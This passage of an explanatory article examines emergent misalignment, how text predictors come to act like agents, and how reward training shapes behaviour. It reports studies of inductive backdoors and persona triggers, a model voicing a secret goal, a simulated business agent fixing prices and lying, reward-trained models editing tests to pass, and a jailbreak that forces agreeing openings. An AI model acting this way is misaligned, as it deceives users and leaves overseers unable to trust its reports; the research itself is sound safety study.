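| Scatological preferences | 8 | 4.5% of coherent answers |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough idea of the range. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) warns that such rates vary with the questions, the judge (usually another language model) and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. In its tests of 8 open models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

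### Why the broad solution wins

A model that learns to give bad medical advice could have learned the rule "give harmful answers" or the rule "give harmful answers if the question is about medicine". Both fit the training examples equally well, since all the examples are about medicine. The second rule looks longer because it has an extra condition.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first needed a model that gave bad advice on one topic and behaved normally otherwise. To get one, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning for changing the model's answers on other topics. They then compared the narrow solution with the broad one that ordinary fine-tuning produces:

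- For efficiency, they scaled each learned change to different sizes and measured the loss on the training topic. At the same size, the broad change gave a lower loss.
- For stability, they added random noise to each change and measured how much the loss rose. It rose faster for the narrow change. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model also became broadly harmful.

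"Efficient" means nearly the same thing here as in the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, and the same caution applies about equating small weights with short descriptions. Pretraining on human text has also already given the model ways of producing harmful answers, and fine-tuning may only need to make them more likely. What matters is therefore the length of the change given the pretrained model, which could be very different from the length of describing the same behavior from scratch.

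Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found several examples of this dependence in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. In one, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. "It is the 19th century" accounts for all the old names in fewer bits than storing each one separately, but only for a model that already knows a great deal about the period.

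In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identified him, yet the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. They also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model took on the murderous goals of that film's robot, even though it had never been trained on those goals.

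The results for insecure code fit the same pattern. When the user asks for flawed code for a class, ordinary helpfulness explains the answers, so the model needs no broader change. When nobody asked for the flaws, ill will may be the shortest explanation available from pretraining. Simplicity therefore favors harmful behavior in some cases and quaint behavior in others, depending on the data and what the model has already learned. None of these experiments shows that simplicity favors hidden goals, because the models gave their harmful answers openly and the tests did not establish that they were pursuing an outcome.

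### Replications and exceptions

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication so far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so consistently across two runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The effect correlated with model size at 0.67, though the few very large models account for most of that correlation.

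They also found from intermediate checkpoints that a model had, on average, learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task before broad misalignment appeared, so stopping training early often avoided it. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the compression account, in which training goes straight to the shortest description. It is compatible with a version in which the model learns the narrow solution faster and the more efficient broad one replaces it later, as in grokking.

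Stopping training early worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned, and none could learn at least 90 percent of the task without becoming misaligned. Medical advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety, so some of this "broad" misalignment may just be the behavior the models were trained on.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They found no schedule that gave clearly better behavior at a similar or lower training loss. With at least 200 test questions, the largest differences were about 1 to 4 points out of 100. This supports the claim that ordinary training tends toward the broad solution, at least for one model and one dataset.

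Other results suggest that superficial features of the data matter a great deal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model with 14 billion weights by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. Only 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

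In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. They also tested whether different datasets produce the same internal change. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction of activity most associated with misalignment lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised that model's rate to 15.3 percent. If the short description were the same ready-made "harmfulness" setting in every case, the second removal should also have reduced misalignment.

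The boundaries of the generalization aren't obvious in advance either. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment varied more with the type of task than with the subject. For instance, a model trained on harmful tutoring was more misaligned when tutoring in other subjects than a model trained on harmful critiques was. A description narrow by subject may therefore not be narrow in the terms the model uses.

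If these effects depend on pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with four models whose pretraining text portrayed AI differently. Some of the models behaved better before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets. Stories about evil AI therefore can't be the only source of the problem. The effects could still depend on pretraining more broadly, because the models could have learned about harmful behavior from what people have written about one another.

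### Has anyone predicted a broad generalization?

Simplicity relative to pretraining can explain why training on insecure code led models to talk of world domination, but researchers offered this explanation only after seeing the result. Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the result was published failed to predict it. Their own measurements require both the narrow and the broad model, so researchers have to produce the misaligned model before they can measure its efficiency. The Hitler and *Terminator* experiments come closer to a prediction, since the researchers presumably built those datasets with a particular outcome in mind. But they could have made a good guess about which character would fit the data without calculating description lengths.

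Li and colleagues showed that some of the variation is visible before fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts. The closer a test prompt's activity was to the training average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates the relationship, because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. The method is also better suited to predicting which prompts will draw harmful answers than whether a new dataset will make a model misbehave.

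*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real forecast. Its forecasters had to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure, such as flattery or deception. They were tested on datasets they had not seen and on the five most capable of the study's 17 models. Each forecaster's score was how often it assigned a higher risk to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast.

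A forecaster trained on the results of earlier fine-tuning runs scored 0.80, clearly better than chance. It used a language model to judge how consistently a dataset pushed toward the failure being predicted and toward misbehavior in general, then combined these judgments with how often the failure had occurred before and how the target model behaved before training. However, the outcomes it predicted were answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the method to remove risky training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

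This forecaster learned from past cases and didn't calculate which generalization was shortest. A direct test of the simplicity account would list several ways a model might generalize from a new dataset, estimate how large a change each would require in the pretrained model, and use those estimates to predict, before training, which one the model would learn. None of these studies did that. Such a test would be difficult because researchers would first have to think of the right candidates, and few people would have listed "behaves as if it were the 19th century" for a dataset of bird names.

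## How a text predictor comes to act like an agent

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its apparent author would, so a model continuing a nineteenth-century text may call the telegraph a recent invention. Most text has an author, and authors write for a reason, such as winning an argument, selling a car or passing an exam. A predictor that infers the author's aim can encode the text in fewer bits. Pretraining therefore pushes a language model to represent goals, even though nobody has given the model a goal.

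### Aims save bits

Suppose a chess player makes 40 moves in a game and has 30 legal options each time. A predictor that treats all legal moves as equally likely needs $\log_2 30\approx4.9$ bits to encode each move, or about 196 bits in total. Another predictor models the player as trying to win, so it can assign a probability of 1/4 to each move the player makes and needs 2 bits per move, or 80 in total.

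To use the assumption, the predictor also needs a procedure for judging which moves help a player win. If that procedure takes 10,000 bits, it isn't worth including for a single game, where it saves only 116. The total savings exceed its length after about 86 games, and the web contains far more than that.

The predictor must also infer each player's goal, since some people move pieces more or less at random. Suppose "wants to win" and "moves at random" start out equally likely. Each of the moves above multiplies the odds in favor of "wants to win" by (1/4)/(1/30), or 7.5. After five moves, the odds are about 24,000 to 1. This applies Bayes' rule as in the two-coin example, except that the hidden source is now a person's goal.

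*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of propositions (A), a third believe another set (B), and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one writer. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. By the fifth token of a new article, a simple linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of writer with 98 percent accuracy. Setting that state to its average for articles by writers who believe only A made the network write propositions from A 89 percent of the time.

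Andreas recounts a similar 2017 experiment with real text. Researchers trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film reviews were favorable with 92 percent accuracy. When the researchers held that neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews.

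### Agency as a short description

Having a goal might just mean behaving in a way that can be described more briefly by assuming that goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind in "Real Patterns" (1991). He counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them bit by bit, even if the description gets some details wrong. By this standard, a chess player's wish to win is real, at least over enough games that assuming the wish saves more bits than it takes to state.

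Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device description specifies directly how a system responds to its inputs. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let $M_d$ be the probability that a weighted mixture of device descriptions gives to the observed behavior, and $M_g$ the probability from a mixture of agent descriptions. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

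$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its description as a device, "heat when it is too cold", is about as long as its description as an agent, "keep the room near 20 degrees". The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as an agent even when it runs without search, because describing it as a device requires listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

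Orseau and colleagues applied the formula to a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The table gives the code length of the triangle's moves in bits.

| Behavior | Described as a device | Described as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon by a poor route | 121 | 104 |
| Changes balloons on the way | 93 | 44 |
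| Moves at random | 204 | 208 |

The triangle on the poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent because reaching that balloon by accident is so unlikely. The 44-bit figure assumes that agents can switch goals. Without that assumption, the agent description takes 133 bits, and the same moves look more like a device's.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the observer's computing power. If running time doesn't matter, a device description can include a general-purpose planner, so an agent description can be shorter by at most about the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing slow programs for this reason. Like epiplexity, agency in this sense measures what an observer with limited resources can usefully find in the data.

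MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score the saving itself. For a system that makes one decision among $N$ options, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log_2 q_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac1N\Big],\qquad q_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid a,s]}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behavior, $a$ is its action in situation $s$, and $U$ is the goal, written as a utility function. The distribution $q_\beta$ is a prediction of what something pursuing $U$ would do. A $\beta$ of zero means acting at random, and a larger $\beta$ means pursuing the goal more reliably. The score is how many bits the best such prediction saves over random guessing.

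MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19.) A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behavior depends on the cheese just as reliably.

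A system's goal-directedness score is provably zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. During pretraining, the next token a language model reads comes from the document, whatever the model predicted. The model therefore scores zero for anything later in the document, however well it models the author's goals. Its score can rise above zero only when a program samples tokens from the model and lets them affect something.

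Even then, the choice of outcome matters. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, because any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for "producing exactly those actions". A more useful test would use an outcome outside the text, such as whether a program the model writes passes its tests.

### Modeling an agent and being one

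Andreas doesn't regard the encyclopedia network as an agent. When sampled freely, it wrote articles consistent with A-type beliefs 31 percent of the time and with B-type beliefs 33 percent of the time, and the rest were consistent only with an author who held both sets of beliefs. No single set of beliefs accounts for all the network's output, but in the right internal state it behaves like an author who has one.

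The pseudonymous writer janus generalized this in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both people, who have plans, and rocks, which don't, but the laws themselves have no plans. On this view, the model is the simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

In "Role play with large language models", Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) prefer to describe chatbot behavior as role play. They consider a chatbot that plays twenty questions and has supposedly thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers. It hadn't settled on an object, as a person playing the game would have. They still warn that a system playing a character who is desperate to survive could, if it can send email,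 do as much harm as a real person in that position.

Predicting a writer can demand more ability than the writer had, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples resembles the page described earlier, with a large number followed by its two prime factors. The page's author only had to multiply two primes, but a model has to factor the number to predict them. The example shows what a perfect score would require, and training doesn't get near a perfect score on such pages. It still refutes the argument that a model trained to predict human text can't become more skilled than the people who wrote it.

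Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its own version of the simulator view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Fine-tuning data then serve as evidence about what sort of character would write the answers in them. This explains emergent misalignment much as the short-description account does.

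In an experiment with Claude Opus 4, researchers started the model's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan about making paperclips. Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But making paperclips is the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal in writing about AI risk, so the model probably took it from there.

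Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behavior, and set out a range of views. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other, the network is like an operating system with no aims, and all the goals belong to the character it runs. In between, post-training might teach the network a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, suppose a model can play Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows events only up to 2020. If training penalizes the model for discussing the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Bob whenever they come up. The system as a whole would then conceal information even though neither character lied.

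These positions mostly agree about what current models do. The differences between them matter for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, because if anything besides the Assistant affected the model's choices, even someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could be surprised.

### When outputs become inputs

To make a predictor act, a program samples a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The model then treats its own tokens as though the document's author had written them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can lead even a perfect predictor to false inferences.

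The simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A predictor learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The records show which box the expert opened but not how the expert knew. From them, the predictor correctly learns that the box someone opens always contains the prize. If it has to choose a box itself, it can only pick at random, yet it will then forecast a prize with certainty when the correct probability is 50 percent. It makes this error because it treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was.

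The error can survive contact with reality. In another of their examples, a gambling machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The predictor has learned from an expert who pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Let $\theta$ be the best arm, $a$ the arm that was pulled, and $o$ the result. A predictor that counts its own pull as evidence computes

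$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

Suppose the predictor happens to pull arm 3 and wins nothing. It started with a 20 percent probability that arm 3 is the best. Treating its own pull as evidence raises that to 60 percent, and the loss lowers it to 33 percent, so the predictor ends up more confident in arm 3 than it was before the pull.

The remedy is to treat the pull as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which drops the middle factor:

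$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The probability for arm 3 then correctly falls from 20 to 8 percent. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds, with arm 1 as the best. All three corrected runs settled on arm 1, but only one uncorrected run did. In another uncorrected run, the predictor pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won 5 times.

A network can learn the corrected forecasts if training lets it act. At each step the network picks an action and continues from there, but its loss depends on the probability it gave to the action an expert would have taken. This requires an expert who can respond to the network's mistakes. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough, because it doesn't show what the expert would do once the network has acted differently from the person recorded. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an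 open problem.

They add that the error is small when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. It probably matters little for a model that writes code and reads the error messages after every attempt, but it matters more for one that writes a long answer without feedback. The second model's own text may also lead it into contexts where a low pretraining loss guarantees almost nothing about its predictions.

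The same mechanism helps keep a sampled character consistent. Suppose a language model starts a chess game by sampling five strong moves. As evidence about the author, those moves favor "wants to win" by about 24,000 to 1, so the model will probably keep playing to win. A model's own choices are worthless as evidence about the world, but inferring a character's aims from them helps make the inference true, because the model also produces what the character does next. Andreas observes that a model starts with no commitment to particular beliefs and that each sampled token narrows them down.

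Marks and colleagues describe attacks that get around a model's safety training by searching for a string of characters that makes the model's reply open with agreement. Because replies that begin by agreeing usually go on to help, the model then helps with the request.

### A general agent has to contain a predictor

So far the argument has gone from prediction to something like agency. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result in the opposite direction. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. The agent observes the state and receives goals that can involve up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. Suppose that for every such goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can see which actions it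 chooses for different goals can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals and 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70 percent of the time, and we want to learn this from the agent's behavior alone. We let the agent choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than $k$ times. A competent agent presses blue when $k$ is small and red when $k$ is large. It switches at around $k=70$, so we can estimate the probability from its choices.

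The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that always makes the best choice for the next step, whatever the environment's probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. They also point out that the theorem shows only that an agent's behavior contains information about the probabilities, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

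The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the new theorem requires $\delta < 1/2$ and gives a looser estimate, though the error still shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The idealized conditions may also be unnecessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the estimates were still accurate on average.

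A model can predict well without being an agent, as weather models do, and the theorem doesn't imply otherwise. But if every general agent needs a predictive model, pretraining may supply a large part of what it takes to build an agent. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find good actions for any well-defined goal without more data. An agent would also need a goal and a way of choosing actions, but both could have short descriptions compared with the world model. *Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses when training might produce this kind of search for good actions by itself.

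The prize-and-frog example shows a gap in this argument. An agent needs to know what will happen if *it* opens a box, but records of experts show what happened when people who had good reasons to open one did so. Text also contains many descriptions of experiments, mistakes and their consequences, which should narrow the gap, but a low loss on text doesn't guarantee that a model can predict the effects of its own actions. Some developers train models directly to predict the effects of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, and tries it both as a separate simulator and as part of the agent itself.

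### Planning and preferences in trained models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model looks ahead, although producing one token at a time does not in principle require it. The researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the feature for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green".

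This is planning in a modest sense, because the model represents an endpoint and chooses earlier words to reach it. It also fits the prediction objective, because poets choose words to set up a rhyme, and a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words more accurately. The experiment can't show how much of the ability came from pretraining, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training. Planning one line of verse is also far from pursuing an outcome over many steps.

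Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) used longer tasks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* to separate how hard a model pursues a goal from how capable it is. They measured each model's abilities on subtasks, calculated how well it could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. A model that can measure a block accurately but stops measuring too soon would get a low score despite its ability. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the consistency suggests that goal-directedness is a measurable trait separate from skill.

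Newer models pursue assigned goals in less acceptable ways. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximize profit in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. "It is trying to maximize profit" is a short and accurate description of this behavior. We can't tell from this example whether the goal belongs to the character or to the network, because either would have received the same instructions.

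Marks and colleagues looked outside the Assistant's replies for signs of goals. In one test they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, which is a reasonable prediction for a stray sentence on the web, and didn't write a poem. If the network had its own aims and was only playing the Assistant, it might have shown some trace of them here, unless it hid them well.

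In another test, the researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and the sides of the coin swapped, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model from which Anthropic had made Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each outcome about 50 percent.

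A fair coin's outcome doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the post-trained model predicted the flip worse than the original did. If the model gives heads 99 percent, its expected loss is about 3.3 bits instead of 1. Its forecast of an event in the text now depended on what the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes and that the network itself has acquired the preferences. The test doesn't distinguish between them, but it shows that a post-trained model is no longer purely a predictor.

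### Does the prediction objective favor goals?

The prediction objective does not rule out goal pursuit. Log loss depends only on the probabilities a model produces, not on how it computes them, and predicting what a determined person would do next may require working out how to get what that person wants. A model that does this well has most of the skills of someone pursuing that goal. Sampling from its predictions then produces purposeful behavior.

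It is much less clear that prediction favors a model that pursues outcomes of its own. In pretraining, a model's output doesn't affect what it reads next, so trying to steer events can't lower its loss and usually raises it. If the true probability of a word is 1/2 and a model assigns it 0.6 in order to influence someone, its loss on that word rises by about 0.03 bits on average. Training pushes against such distortions where they are common, but rare ones barely change the average loss.

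The prediction objective therefore favors models that can portray agents with goals, but it neither rewards nor rules out a model having goals of its own. The coin-flip preference fits this reading, since the pretrained model mostly lacked it. The preference appeared after post-training, in which developers began to score the model on its own text.

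## Reward training and pretraining loss as a measure of capability

Reinforcement learning scores a model on text it generates, rather than on the human-written text used in pretraining. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model gives each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. For a coding problem, the reward might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The trained model still gives a probability to every possible next token, so one could use it as a compressor. But its probabilities now depend on what earns reward as well as on what an author would probably write.

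### Reward as reweighting

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, which they call the base model. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to an answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability that the trained model gives it, and $r(x)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(x)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the trained model's answers. The constant $b$ is the penalty per nat of divergence, so each nat is worthwhile only if it adds at least $b$ of reward.

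The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) discuss in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as $b\ln Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is where $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

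Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, and $e^{r(x)/b}$ acts as the evidence, much as the flips did in the two-coin example. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, even if there is only one such answer. Korbak and colleagues regard this as a flaw in plain reward maximization, because a language model is supposed to produce varied text.

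The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the base model. Suppose the base model solves a hard coding task honestly in one attempt out of 100,000, and edits the tests so that they pass in one attempt out of 1,000. Both outcomes earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The table gives the best possible model for several values of $b$.

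| | Fails the tests | Edits the tests | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $b=1$ | 99.7% | 0.27% | 0.003% |
| $b=0.2$ | 87% | 13% | 0.13% |
| $b=0.1$ | 4% | 95% | 0.95% |

Cheating stays a hundred times as common as honest success in every row, so the penalty affects how often the model passes the tests but not how it passes them. A developer who looked only at the reward would see the success rate rise from near zero to 96 percent.

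The model goes from mostly failing at $b=0.2$ to mostly cheating at $b=0.1$. If the base model does something with probability $p$, making it routine takes about $\ln(1/p)$ nats of drift, which is 6.9 nats when $p$ is one in a thousand. At $b=0.2$, this much drift reduces the reward by 1.4, which is more than cheating adds, but at $b=0.1$ it reduces the reward by 0.69, which is less than cheating adds.

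Real training only approaches this optimum, and it probably makes the problem in the example worse at first. The model learns from the answers it writes, and it will edit the tests long before it writes an honest solution. The base probabilities also depend on which character the model is simulating, and rewarding an act can make the character who would do it more likely too.

### The best of a thousand answers

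Developers can also use a reward without training anything. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program asks the model for $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. It's possible to calculate how far the resulting system is from the base model. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

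$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With 1,000 answers, the divergence is at most 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits. It is smaller if some answers tie.

Suppose the reward favors something that the base model does in one answer out of a thousand, such as editing the tests. The chance that at least one of 1,000 answers contains it is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63 percent, so selecting by reward makes this rare behavior the most common outcome. With 5,000 answers the chance is 99 percent, while the limit on the divergence rises only to 10.8 bits.

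These are small numbers for a whole answer. If the reward distinguishes only between answers that contain the act and answers that don't, the actual divergence with 1,000 answers is 5.4 bits. Compressing the base model's ordinary answers with the new system's probabilities would take about 1.4 extra bits per answer, or 0.0014 bits per token if an answer has 1,000 tokens. So the system is still an excellent predictor of what the base model would write, even though it cheats most of the time.

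Best-of-$n$ sampling can't multiply the probability of any answer by more than $n$, so with 1,000 answers, an act that the base model performs once in a billion answers remains rarer than one in a million. Reward training can multiply the probability by much more, up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, with $b=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, there is no limit on the factor for any answer the base model could possibly write.

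Best-of-$n$ sampling does not change the weights, so the model inside the system keeps the same pretraining loss. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an AI system by that loss, as some people at the leading laboratories now propose.

### Loss and benchmark scores

For base models, there is fairly good evidence that loss measures capability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. It also measured how well each model compressed related text, using bits per character so that differences between tokenizers would not distort the comparison. In each area, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of around −0.95.

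Those models are now old, and the result is mainly of historical interest. Like other correlations across models of different sizes, it is fairly weak evidence. Still, the models came from many organizations and differed in data and design, so the straight line is more impressive than it would be within one model family. The study was about base models, so we can't learn from it what happens after reward training.

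In November 2026, Pachocki made a much more ambitious case for perplexity as a measure that developers could compare with one another and use in shared safety standards. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of files from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the essay reports log-perplexities on that test of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the essay predicts further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

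Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that these figures use natural logarithms. Converting them gives the following.

| | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| Model with the mathematical results | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| Expected window | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 1.97–2.01 |

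The window happens to include one bit per token, or a perplexity of 2, but that value has no special significance in information theory. With a tokenizer that cut the code into longer pieces, the same ability would correspond to more bits per token.

These small differences add up. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, the model at 0.76 saves about 216 bits compared with GPT-4. The average doesn't show where the savings come from. The model might do slightly better on every token, or it might do about as well as GPT-4 on 99 tokens out of 100 and far better on the remaining one, which could be the token that requires understanding the program. People who use the model would probably notice the second kind of improvement more.

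That may be why no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a remark quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.70 to 0.68 therefore extrapolates from the general pattern that models with lower loss have been more capable. The pattern is real, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well a measure of next-token prediction still tracks performance in practice, but it isn't precise enough to predict which abilities a reduction of a few hundredths of a nat will bring.

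### A sudden acceleration

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's 13 published models. Cotra and Denain report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and just under a year at the new one. At the new rate, a further fall to 0.70 would take less than five months.

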